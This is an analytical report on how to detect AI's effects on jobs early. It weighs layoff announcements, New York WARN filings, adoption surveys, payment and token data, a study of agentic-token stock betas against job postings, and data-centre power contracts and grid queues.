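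Procter & Gamble probably accounts for much of the consumer products figure. Its 7,000 job cuts would make up 42% of the total, and Challenger may have recorded more, because announced cuts in Ohio, where the company is based, rose from 1,380 to 15,790. Announced cuts also rose in Illinois, from 2,058 to 7,160. Allstate, an insurer that cited AI as a factor in its own cuts, is based there. If Challenger filed both companies' cuts under AI, they could account for most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI that month.

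The Challenger data are known to be volatile, according to Fortune (2025). Total cuts fell from 153,074 in October 2025 to 71,321 in November. Telecommunications firms made up 15,139 of the November cuts (CME Group, 2025). *US Layoff Plans Ease, But Still Most for November Since 2022* (Fanzeres, 2025) reported that Verizon led the telecommunications cuts.

Even the yearly comparison depends heavily on one employer. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than the 1,170,821 announced in the same months of 2025. But the 2025 total included 293,753 cuts linked to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive. Without those, the drop is about 21%.

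Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thinks the change in November was that consumer goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI. This matters because an automation wave would have to spread beyond technology, where firms announced 44% fewer cuts than a year before. But the evidence for a spread is thin if it rests on two companies. Counting the firms that cite AI each month, and the industries they belong to, would give a steadier measure than counting jobs, because a very large company would count no more than a regional insurer.

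The AI-attributed cuts are also small compared with ordinary layoffs. Employers lay off or discharge about 1% of US employees a month, or roughly 1.6 million people. November's AI-attributed cuts equal about 1.3% of that, and some of them won't happen until 2030. The layoff rate was near a historic low in October. *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported new jobless claims of 181,000 at the start of December, the lowest since 1969. If AI is causing layoffs, it isn't yet causing enough to raise the total.

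### New York's empty checkbox

Layoff notices are a stricter source than announcements because federal and state Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) laws require larger employers to tell the authorities about mass layoffs and closures in advance, including the place, date and number of workers. Blake (2026), in *List of companies laying off employees in December*, found notices covering more than 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs that month. Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream and Comcast accounted for 3,221 of them, so a few companies can dominate the total in notices too.

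New York is the exception in asking employers whether technology contributed to layoffs. Governor Hochul ordered the change in January 2025, and since that March the state has asked on its form about "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks the box must name the technology. By 18 May 2026, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had cited AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). They gave reasons such as the economy, a lost contract, bankruptcy or relocation.

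If automation had contributed to the layoffs in 5% of 160 filings, and every employer had answered truthfully, the chance that none would tick the automation box would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about 1 in 3,700. If the true share were 1%, the chance would be about 20%. So either automation played a part in very few of these layoffs, or some employers didn't report it.

Challenger's figures make the first explanation hard to accept in full. AI accounted for 4.7% of announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2025 and 21% in the same months of 2026. Challenger counts jobs across the country, while the other measure counts companies in one state, so the two aren't directly comparable. A few very large employers could account for a high share of jobs and a low share of companies, but a share of zero is still surprising.

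Employers also have innocent reasons for leaving the box blank. The state changed the form but not the underlying law, so a company may not know whether it has to answer. The form doesn't make clear what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the main cause or just one of several. A lawyer filling in the form would probably choose the answer that commits the company to the least. A firm that shrinks by not replacing people who leave never files a notice, so the form misses the most common way AI seems to reduce jobs.

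### Why the two records disagree

Public layoff announcements are partly aimed at investors, who may take a layoff as a sign of weak sales. By attributing the layoff to AI, a company can present it as a gain in efficiency. The investment site 24/7 Wall St. took the same view of the November announcements, telling shareholders that AI had become a way for established companies such as Procter & Gamble and Allstate to raise their profit margins. Klarna talked most about its AI savings while it was preparing to go public.

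Companies get no such reward for ticking the box on a state filing. The tick is a written statement that machines replaced workers, which journalists and unions can find and a lawyer may quote. Companies that expect stricter laws also have a reason not to start a record of such layoffs now. A bill that New York legislators introduced in 2026 would require employers with at least 50 full-time staff in the state to give notice before AI or other automation eliminates jobs. Affected workers would get 90 days of continued employment or pay, or a place in a retraining programme. Employers that wilfully broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

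Critics therefore suspect that many firms blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice often called AI washing. Their case is plausible but indirect. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) argued that labour-market data didn't support employers' claims, and low layoffs do show that AI isn't yet replacing workers on a large scale. But 142,393 cuts over eleven months would be hard to detect among more than 17 million ordinary layoffs even if AI had caused them all, so national data can't settle whether a particular company is telling the truth.

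A company that cuts jobs "because of AI" may mean that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to by 2030, or that the cuts help pay for its AI spending. In that last case, the claim is true, but AI has not taken over anyone's tasks. The first meaning matters most for early warning, but announcements rarely make clear which one applies. Challenger and Lightcast have both said that a company's plan should name the work that AI changes, and analysts could usefully apply the same test. They could check an insurer's statement that AI now reads 60% of its claims letters, but not a mention of "AI-driven efficiency".

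The most direct test would be to list the companies that publicly cited AI for a layoff and check their New York notices for the same round of cuts. If a company blamed AI publicly but not on its notice, at least one of the statements was misleading, unless the New York jobs were cut for some other reason. For now, Challenger's figure probably overstates the number of jobs that AI has already replaced, and New York's zero probably understates it.

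### The missing white-collar jobs

Hiring freezes leave no record, so some researchers estimate their effect by comparing the number of jobs with what it would have been if hiring had continued as before. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a US labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published such an estimate in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The researchers concluded that the gap came from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

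This agrees with the payroll evidence that the fall in young people's employment comes from reduced hiring. It is also much larger than any count of AI layoffs. But it measures the gap between an actual figure and a trend line, and the line's position depends on which years are used to draw it.

An invented example shows how much the starting year matters. An economy had 23 million white-collar jobs in 2005, 25 million in 2007, 24 million in 2010 after a recession, 30 million in 2019 and 32 million in 2026. For each of the first three years, the table draws a straight line from that year's job count through the 2019 count and extends it to 2026.

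| Trend period | Growth per year (millions) | Jobs expected in 2026 (millions) | Missing jobs (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2019 | 0.50 | 33.5 | 1.5 |
| 2007–2019 | 0.42 | 32.9 | 0.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 0.67 | 34.7 | 2.7 |

The economy is the same in every row. A trend that starts at the bottom of a recession treats the recovery as normal growth, which triples the gap compared with a trend that starts just before the recession. Assuming that jobs grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant number also raises the gap for 2005–2019 from 1.5 million to 2.3 million. A careful researcher would fit the line through every year, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The 2005–2019 period was a sensible compromise because it includes both a recession and a long recovery, but a range of estimates would have been more informative than one number.

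The real figures also suggest some over-hiring. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, when it must have been about 32.6 million. The trend line reaches 33.4 million in late 2026. If the line rises by more than about 230,000 jobs a year, or 0.7%, it was below 32.6 million in April 2023, so employers had more white-collar staff than the trend predicted. Growth from 2005 to 2019 was probably at least that fast. In that case there were no missing jobs in early 2023, and some of the later fall only brought employment back to the line.

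Over-hiring explains a return to the trend but not a drop 1.5 million below it, so something has since kept employers from hiring at the old pace. The researchers name higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic hiring as possible causes alongside AI. They found that, in industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole. This is slightly stronger evidence for AI than the overall drop, but the same kinds of industry hired most heavily in 2021.

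The missing jobs also don't imply an equal number of unemployed people. An extra 1.5 million unemployed would raise the national unemployment rate by almost a point, and the rate was 4% in November. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023, and many people who would once have taken office jobs have probably taken one of those.

### October's job openings

The official figures for October 2026 came out a week after the missing-jobs estimate and seemed to contradict it. Employers had 7.7 million openings, 214,000 more than in September and the most since May 2024, according to ABC News's *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). Finance and insurance gained 162,000 openings and professional and business services gained 108,000, even though AI is supposed to be taking this kind of work. Openings in all other sectors combined fell by about 56,000.

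October's rise is weak evidence against the gloomiest account of the missing jobs, in which employers have permanently lost interest in office workers. Industry figures swing widely from month to month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that in December 2025 openings fell by 257,000 in professional and business services and by 120,000 in finance and insurance. In January, finance and insurance gained 184,000. October's rise is no bigger than movements that have reversed within weeks, and the figures are preliminary.

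Finance openings can also rise while demand for junior analysts falls, because the industry total includes tellers, security guards and engineers who build AI systems.

The more serious problem is that a rise in openings doesn't show that employers hired more people. The survey counts jobs open on the last business day of the month, and hires across the economy fell that month. Employers may have advertised jobs and then held back from filling them, or AI may have made vacancies easier to post. It could equally be that employers wanted people and hadn't found them yet, in which case the hires will follow in a month or two.

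Hires in finance and professional services over the winter will help decide between these readings. Even if employers filled all 270,000 extra openings with additional staff, that would close less than a fifth of the 1.5 million gap, and the trend line rises every month. A real recovery in white-collar hiring would have to last several quarters, and it would be evidence against the idea that AI is steadily replacing office workers. If openings stay high into the spring while hires in those industries stay flat, the missing-jobs estimate will look stronger, and openings will look like a poor guide to employers' plans.

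## Purchases of AI by firms and governments

A firm usually has to pay for AI, or at least start using it, before AI can take over any of its work. Purchase records could therefore change before job postings do, and they don't depend on how employers explain layoffs. The three main records are card and invoice payments, a government survey of firms, and public contracts. They give different estimates of how far AI has spread. In September 2026, adoption was 56% of businesses in the payments data and about 24% in the survey.

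### Card and invoice payments

Ramp, a US company that supplies corporate cards and pays bills for other businesses, publishes a monthly index of AI adoption among more than 85,000 of its American customers. Software reads the line items on their receipts and bills, and a business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses were adopters, up 12.1 points from a year earlier. The index comes out quickly, and the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) discussed September's figure by 19 October.

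A payment doesn't show that anyone uses the product. The Ramp AI Index also misses free tools, AI that staff buy on personal accounts, and AI built into other software. In *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, gives the example of Google's Gemini, which many firms receive as part of their Google Workspace plan. But the index's sample may overstate adoption, because a business that picks a new, AI-minded payments company may be more willing than most to buy AI. Kharazian calls this a fair criticism in *How we built The Ramp AI Index*.

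A yes-or-no measure also gives a firm with one chatbot subscription the same weight as a firm that runs agents all day. Among Ramp customers that paid for AI in September, the median firm spent $15.70 per employee, while the top 1% typically spent $9,567.53. A firm could move from one figure to the other without changing the index. Ramp now also tracks spending per employee because, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, adoption is fast approaching 100%. That claim seems premature with adoption at 55.9%, but tracking spending is a good change.

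Spending is also an imperfect measure of AI use because prices fall, so a firm could give AI far more work while its bill barely changed. Between late September and late October 2026, weekly spending on tokens (the units of text that AI models process) rose 8.9% among the firms whose token bills Ramp tracks, while the number of tokens rose 37.1%, so the average price per token fell by about a fifth.

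### The Census Bureau's survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers about 1.2 million businesses. The U.S. Census Bureau splits them into six panels of roughly 200,000 and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each firm answers every 12 weeks for a year, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). Unlike Ramp's customers, the sample is nationally representative. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0% of firms had used AI, according to survey figures reproduced on the consultancy Kent Applied's page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Results usually appear within three weeks of the period they describe.

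Consecutive surveys sample different firms, so small changes between them mean little. The rate fell from 18.9% to 17.5% between two surveys in early 2026, then rose to 18.2% in the next. An average over six surveys, which includes every panel once, is steadier.

The survey's wording has caused more trouble than its sampling. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, recounts that the share saying yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. In November 2025 the Census Bureau began asking about "any of its business functions", and the share jumped to between 17% and 18%. The federal shutdown had also stopped collection from 1 October to 13 November, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6*. The official series has a gap and a change of definition in the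 months when use of AI agents began to climb.

The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, wondered whether the new wording would confuse people. The readings went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then 25.0%, so any effect looks small.

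In autumn 2025, both sources misleadingly suggested that the spread of AI was stalling. Willison recalls a widely shared September chart, based on the Census figures, in which AI use at firms with 250 or more employees fell from about 14% to 12%. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* then reported no growth in November, with adoption at 45%. Under the new question, use at those large firms rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in early October.

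The survey's most useful question for early warning may be whether firms expect to use AI within six months, because the answers can be checked. About 9% expected to at the start of 2025, and actual use had reached about that level by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). TechInformed describes a similar test by the Bureau of Economic Analysis, in which just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months and just over 21% did. The first forecasts, in 2023, were too high, but more recently firms have slightly underestimated their use. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put expected use at no more than 23% up to early May, and six months later the actual figure was 25%. The answers therefore give six months' warning of adoption, but not of any effect on jobs.

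### Why figures for the same month differ

Surveys of managers report even higher rates of AI use. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares figures from Ramp and the Census Bureau with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly.

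| Source | Who is counted | What counts as adoption | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 85,000+ US customers | Any payment for AI in the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Census Bureau survey | A representative sample of US employers | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 24.6%, two weeks to 4 October 2026 |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69%, published February 2026 |
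| McKinsey | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90%, May–June 2026 |

Much of the spread comes from how each source weights firms. The Census rate gives a two-person plumbing business as much weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Such a gap can arise when large firms are more likely to use AI. For example, if 16% of 950 firms with 5 employees each and 40% of 50 firms with 200 employees each use AI, then 17% of firms use it, but they employ 32% of the workers. For someone worried about an automation wave, the share of workers employed by firms that use AI is probably the more useful figure.

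Firm size can't explain the gap between Ramp and the Census Bureau, though. Ramp's small businesses had an adoption rate of 50.0%, while no group of firms with fewer than 50 employees in the Census survey exceeded 24%. Industry explains more of it. Ramp's health care firms were 13 points below its overall rate, while in the Census survey health care was 3 points above the overall rate. One likely reason is that software and finance firms, where adoption is 74% to 80%, make up a large part of Ramp's total. Another is that clinics may get AI inside their medical software, which wouldn't show up in Ramp's data.

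Kharazian thinks many firms already pay for AI while telling the Census Bureau they don't use it. That must happen sometimes, since whoever fills in the form may not know what the marketing team has bought. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* examined a similar gap between firm surveys, which found 5% to 7% adoption, and worker surveys, which found much higher rates. It attributed most of the gap to measurement, chiefly question wording. According to the Federal Reserve, 41% of workers and 18% of firms used AI in late 2025.

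Changes within one series, measured with the same question, are more informative than these levels. None of the levels is the true rate, and a warning shouldn't depend on any of them. Both series show steady growth and no jump. Ramp's rate rose by about a quarter in the year to September 2026, and the Census rate rose by about two fifths in eleven months.

### Government contracts

Governments, unlike private firms, have to publish many of their purchases. In the United States, USAspending.gov lists federal contracts. Agencies generally report an award within three business days, but the public sees Defense Department contracts only after 90 days. The European Union's database, Tenders Electronic Daily, covers contracts above a threshold, which is about €140,000 for goods and services that central governments buy. Buyers there have 30 days to publish an award, but they publish the invitation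 to bid months earlier, so a plan to buy AI can become public long before the buyer pays for it.

AI purchases are hard to identify in both databases because neither has a field for them. Both classify purchases by product codes, and the European list of codes dates from 2008. Researchers therefore search the free-text descriptions for terms such as "artificial intelligence", or look for known suppliers. These searches miss AI bought under a contract described only as a software renewal, but may count the full value of a large consultancy contract that mentions AI once. Neither database produces an AI total, so there is no September figure to compare with Ramp's.

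*The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (2024), by Larson, Denford and colleagues at the Brookings Institution, used the keyword method to find federal AI contracts. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of these contracts rose from $355 million to $4.56 billion, while the money agencies had committed rose from $261 million to $675 million. Potential value is a ceiling that the agency may never reach, so a single large contract can sharply raise the total. OpenAI's June 2025 contract with the Defense Department had a ceiling of $200 million, of which the department initially committed about $2 million.

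Low prices can also make spending data understate adoption. In August 2025 the US government's central purchasing agency arranged for federal agencies to get ChatGPT or Claude for a year for $1, so a whole department could adopt a chatbot while adding only a dollar to recorded spending.

Classified contracts do not appear on USAspending. Other AI purchases are hard to identify because an agency can use a model through its existing cloud account or buy it from a software reseller, and the record then names the cloud company or the reseller. In Europe, a public body can sign one broad framework agreement and place many orders under it without a separate notice for each. Coverage is worst for the intelligence agencies and armed forces, which might be the first to buy a striking new capability. Contract data are the weakest of the three sources as an early warning. They are better for checking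 afterward whether an agency has moved from trials to large commitments with a named supplier.

### Agents in the token data

Counting the tokens AI systems process avoids both the yes-or-no problem and the price problem. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public study of this kind. It uses records from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to more than 400 AI models from many developers. The records cover about two quadrillion tokens, roughly 2% of world use.

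OpenRouter records whether each response ends with the model calling an outside tool, for example to run code or edit a file. The tokens in these responses, called agentic tokens, are a reasonable sign that the model was carrying out a task and not just answering a question.

| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 8.3 | 7.2% |
| May 2025 | 9.9 | 15.4% |
| June 2025 | 9.7 | 8.5% |
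| September 2025 | 21.4 | 8.5% |
| October 2025 | 22.4 | 10.3% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 21.5% |
| February 2026 | 47.9 | 44.8% |
| September 2026 (27 days) | 483.3 | 76.8% |

On 29 September 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, which could work on its own for longer than earlier versions, together with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agentic share, which had stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% for four months, then rose every month for a year. Agentic tokens grew about 200-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, while all other tokens grew less than sixfold. This is the clearest case so far of a jump in AI capability showing up in purchasing data. Ramp's adoption rate and the Census survey showed no comparable change.

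The signal still emerged more slowly than it seems in hindsight. The share didn't pass its May 2025 level until December, more than two months after the release, and it rose fastest in early 2026. By then other new models and agent products were on sale, so the data can't show how much of the rise was due to Claude Code.

The May figure could easily have caused a false alarm. Agentic tokens more than doubled that month and then nearly halved in June, perhaps because a few large customers came and went. A warning set in advance to go off whenever the agentic share doubled within a month would have gone off in February, March, April and May 2025, when the totals were tiny, but not in December, when the share rose by a factor of only 1.8. A fixed threshold of 20% would have done better, but nobody had a reason to choose that number beforehand.

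A 76.8% share of tokens does not imply an equal share of the work, because agents reread long files at every step. In a sample of requests from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks made up 24.5% of requests but 66.5% of tokens.

Purchases provide no information about unreleased models, because customers can't buy them and developers don't pay themselves to use them. The agents that Anthropic's staff use, for example, would not appear in these records. At best, token data could confirm a capability jump within a few months of a product launch.

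### From token growth to job postings

Borri and colleagues then asked whether the growth of agents affects hiring. They couldn't see which companies used OpenRouter, so they inferred from the stock market which firms are sensitive to agents.

They began with what they call the agentic factor, the weekly growth in agentic tokens:

factor = log(agentic tokens this week) − log(agentic tokens last week)

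For each listed firm they ran a regression over the latest 26 weeks, with returns measured above the risk-free interest rate:

firm's weekly return = α + β × factor + γ × market return + error

β, the firm's agentic beta, measures how much its shares move with agent use once the general movement of the market is taken out. The factor's typical weekly swing, its standard deviation, is about 36%. If a retailer's shares do 0.5% better than the market would predict in a week when agent use grows 36% faster than normal, its β is 0.5 ÷ 36, or about 0.014. The team rescaled the betas each month so that one unit equals one standard deviation across firms.

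A high beta means that investors value the firm more highly when AI agents spread, possibly because they expect it to save on labour. The betas do seem to be related to AI. Firms with a beta one standard deviation higher were 1.39 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents in their stock-market filings over the next six months, compared with an average of 5.5%, and their managers also mentioned agents more often on calls with investors.

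To measure the outcome, the team matched Lightcast's postings to 1,784 listed companies and compared each firm's average monthly postings over the next few months with its average over the previous three. The estimates below cover six months and adjust for industry and firm characteristics such as size, sales growth and recent share performance.

| Change in posting growth per standard deviation | Agentic beta | Broad AI beta |
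|---|---|---|
| All months, each beta on its own | −2.11% | −0.41% (not significant) |
| All months, both betas together | −2.47% | +0.78% (not significant) |
| After Claude Code 2.0, agentic beta on its own | −4.73% | |
| After Claude Code 2.0, both betas together | −4.15% | −1.04% (not significant) |

The broad beta uses the growth of all tokens, spending and active users, so the comparison suggests that chatbots in general matter less than agents. The one exception is that over nine months the broad beta on its own predicts 2.14% slower growth, a statistically significant effect that disappears once the regression includes the agentic beta.

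The lower half of the table comes from an event study. The team fixed each firm's beta three days before the release of Claude Code 2.0, so that later share-price moves couldn't affect it, and tracked postings monthly. The gap in postings between high-beta and low-beta firms was statistically indistinguishable from zero in every month from January 2024 until the release, so there is no visible pre-trend. It was negative in every month from October 2025 to June 2026. Most studies of postings and payrolls around ChatGPT's release can't show such a clean break.

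The slowdown is concentrated in postings for non-senior jobs, which make up about 90% of the total. These grew 4.54% less per standard deviation, while the estimate for senior jobs was close to zero. Postings that expected applicants to use AI tools hardly changed either, and advertised pay did not fall.

### How much weight the result can bear

Borri and colleagues checked their result by estimating the betas over windows from 20 to 34 weeks, adding other standard stock-market factors, measuring posting growth differently and comparing firms hiring for the same occupation. The six-month estimate for all months was at least 1.46% and statistically significant in every version. A beta built from non-agentic tokens had almost no predictive power.

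These checks make it unlikely that the result is an artifact of the method, but they all use data from the same period. Judging by the number of observations, the six-month estimates start from only seven months, July 2025 to January 2026. The outcomes they measure overlap almost entirely with the nine months after the release. The two halves of the table are therefore close to being one finding, based on a single episode.

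OpenRouter's 2% share of world token use matters less if use there rises and falls with use elsewhere, which is doubtful in some cases. In the 2026 sample, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, handled 69% of OpenRouter's tokens, while Anthropic and OpenAI handled 97% among Ramp's customers. This mismatch affects the event study less, because open-weight models had only 9% of agentic tokens when the team measured the pre-release betas. But the study's 26-week window includes the unexplained spike of May 2025.

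The betas are also very noisy. If a share's own weekly movements have a standard deviation of 5%, which is ordinary for a medium-sized company, then over 26 weeks the standard error of its estimated response to a typical swing in the factor is about 5 ÷ √26, or 1%. The average response of health care shares, the most negative of any industry, is only −0.47%. Pure noise would weaken the link with postings and couldn't create one, so it isn't a reason to dismiss the result. But one can infer very little about any one company from its beta, which on its own accounts for about 1% of the differences in posting growth between firms.

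A more serious worry is that the pre-release betas may reflect other news that moved share prices. The window for these betas opened at the end of March 2025, days before the US government announced sweeping tariffs and the market plunged and recovered. Agentic tokens were growing quickly in the same weeks. A company whose shares recovered in late April and May could therefore have a high beta because of its exposure to tariffs, and tariffs might also have affected its hiring later in the year. Controls for industry and recent share performance remove some of this effect, but probably not all.

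Borri and colleagues found the link with postings only for agentic tokens on closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, and not for open-weight models. They think the most capable models are the ones that matter, but it is also possible that investors react to launches and announcements by the leading developers, and token counts merely rise at the same time. After adding controls, they found no consistent link between posting growth at these firms and the exposure scores that most earlier studies rely on, including those of Eloundou and colleagues. Either the scores miss how agents affect a business, or the beta picks up something besides AI.

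Nine months after the release, average postings had risen 7.1% at the quarter of firms with the lowest betas and fallen 1.3% at the quarter with the highest, so the gap came mostly from the exposed firms' failure to grow. The study covers only listed companies, which account for about 18% of US postings in the database, so it leaves out start-ups, most small employers and the public sector.

### What the buyers themselves did

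The agentic beta reflects investors' guesses about who will be affected, but records of actual buyers show a different pattern. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment data to workforce records for 21,559 firms. The heaviest spenders on AI increased their headcount by about 10% after adopting it, and their entry-level headcount by 12%. Light spenders showed no significant change.

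In Ramp's sample, the companies that bought the most AI were the ones hiring. They were already larger, more technical and faster-growing, so AI may have had little to do with their hiring. Ramp also sells to firms that buy AI and has an interest in good news about them. Still, the finding weakens the case for treating rising AI purchases as a direct warning of job losses.

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.6% said it had cut employment and 2.8% said it had raised it. Two years later, with far more firms using AI, the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%, as Tabarrok reports. Nine in ten of the executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect on employment over the past three years. But the executives expected AI to cut their headcount by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees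 expected it to add 0.5%.

These results may be compatible. Borri and colleagues measured new job advertisements at large listed companies after agents arrived, while the second Census question covered a period that ended by early 2026. Few managers would report jobs they never advertised as an effect of AI. Heavy buyers of AI could also be taking business from rivals that then hire less, in which case the buyers would grow while total employment stayed the same.

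The obvious next step is to replace the beta with actual purchases. Ramp has data on which firms increased their spending on agents after September 2025, and Lightcast has those firms' job postings. If heavy buyers outside the technology industry cut non-senior postings relative to similar firms that bought little, the case that agents are reducing hiring would no longer depend on share prices. If they didn't, the 4.73% would look more like evidence about investors than about agents' effect on hiring.

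## Energy contracts and grid connection requests

Purchase records cover only AI products already on sale, but developers have to arrange electricity for the computers behind those products much earlier. Power contracts and grid requests therefore change before purchases, job postings or payrolls do. They are also easy to misread. In August 2026, companies were asking to connect about 474 gigawatts of new demand to the Texas grid, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). That is more than five times the most the grid has ever supplied at once. By comparison, the large sites already running there accounted for 5.9 gigawatts in April.

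### From land option to first operation

A data-centre developer usually begins by paying a landowner for an option, the right to buy a site later at an agreed price. The developer then asks the local utility for a grid connection, and the utility and grid operator study whether the lines can carry the load. If they can, or if someone will pay for new lines, the developer signs an interconnection agreement. Someone also has to buy the electricity, often through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract with a generator. These steps overlap, and the times below are rough.

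| Step | Typical time | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Weeks to months | A small share of the land price |
| Grid request and study | Several months to two years | Study fees and engineering work |
| Interconnection agreement | At the end of the study | Deposits and payments for new lines |
| Power purchase contract | Signed at any stage, often for 10 to 20 years | Mostly payments due once power flows |
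| Construction | One to two years for the first buildings | The cost of the buildings, then of the chips |
| First operation | Months or years to reach full power | Nearly everything |

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest sites. Lancium, which developed the land, announced it in 2021 as a campus for bitcoin mining and other heavy computing. Builders started on the AI data centre in June 2024, and its first machines were working for OpenAI by September 2025. An analyst who found the original plans would have known about a large computing site almost four years in advance, but not that it would train AI.

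In Texas, developers first make a firm financial commitment at the interconnection agreement. According to lli-radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an independent guide to the state's rules, a provisional share of grid capacity becomes firm only when the developer signs that agreement and makes financial commitments.

Much more money is spent after the interconnection agreement. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the average construction cost that year at $11.7 million per megawatt, so a 1,200-megawatt site would cost about $14 billion to build, excluding chips. The interconnection agreement is therefore good evidence that someone means to use the site, but the chip order is much better evidence of how much computing it will hold.

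### Microsoft's contract for Three Mile Island

In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its owner, Constellation Energy, had shut the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. The 1979 accident happened in the reactor next to it. Constellation planned to restart the closed reactor in 2028 as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

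In June 2026, federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid rights to the Crane restart from another of its plants, in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The restart needs these rights because even an old power station must have permission to feed the grid. *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (Acharya, 2026) gives the new target for the restart as before the end of 2027. In September, the nuclear regulator finished its environmental review and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026).

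The date could still slip. The reactor is one of three that US owners are trying to revive, and no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it, according to The Express' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026).

The contract is an early signal because it comes about three years ahead of the electricity. Constellation put the cost of the restart at about $1.6 billion and would hardly have spent that without a buyer. But Microsoft said it wanted the power to match the consumption of its data centres in the region with carbon-free electricity. The reactor will feed the shared grid, and no particular data centre depends on it. Counting both its 835 megawatts as new AI capacity and the data centres that Microsoft connects to the same grid would count some of the demand twice.

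Later deals give a rough idea of how badly technology companies want power. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* reported that the two companies have agreed on a $4.3 billion project to get 890 more megawatts out of existing reactors by upgrading equipment. That is about $4.8 million per megawatt, compared with $1.9 million for the restart. The difference is only weak evidence that buyers have become more eager, because the two sums may not cover the same things and the cheapest projects tend to go first.

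### The Texas queue

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, keeps a queue of large electricity users asking to connect. Roughly 90% of the requested power is for data centres. The queue held 38 gigawatts in September 2022, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*. It had reached 63 gigawatts by the end of 2024 and 226 by November 2025 (Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*), and then more than doubled by August 2026.

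The first two columns below show the April 2026 breakdown from Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. The probabilities in the third column are invented to show how an analyst could discount the total.

| Status | Gigawatts | Assumed chance of being built | Expected gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 2% | 6.4 |
| Studies under review | 93.7 | 15% | 14.1 |
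| Studies approved | 22.0 | 50% | 11.0 |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 | 90% | 2.9 |
| Operating | 5.9 | 100% | 5.9 |
| Total | 445.8 | | 40.3 |

On these assumptions, the queue would produce about 40 gigawatts, or 9% of its total. Another 100 gigawatts of requests without studies would raise expected demand by only 2 gigawatts. Headline figures for the total almost entirely reflect the requests in the top row.

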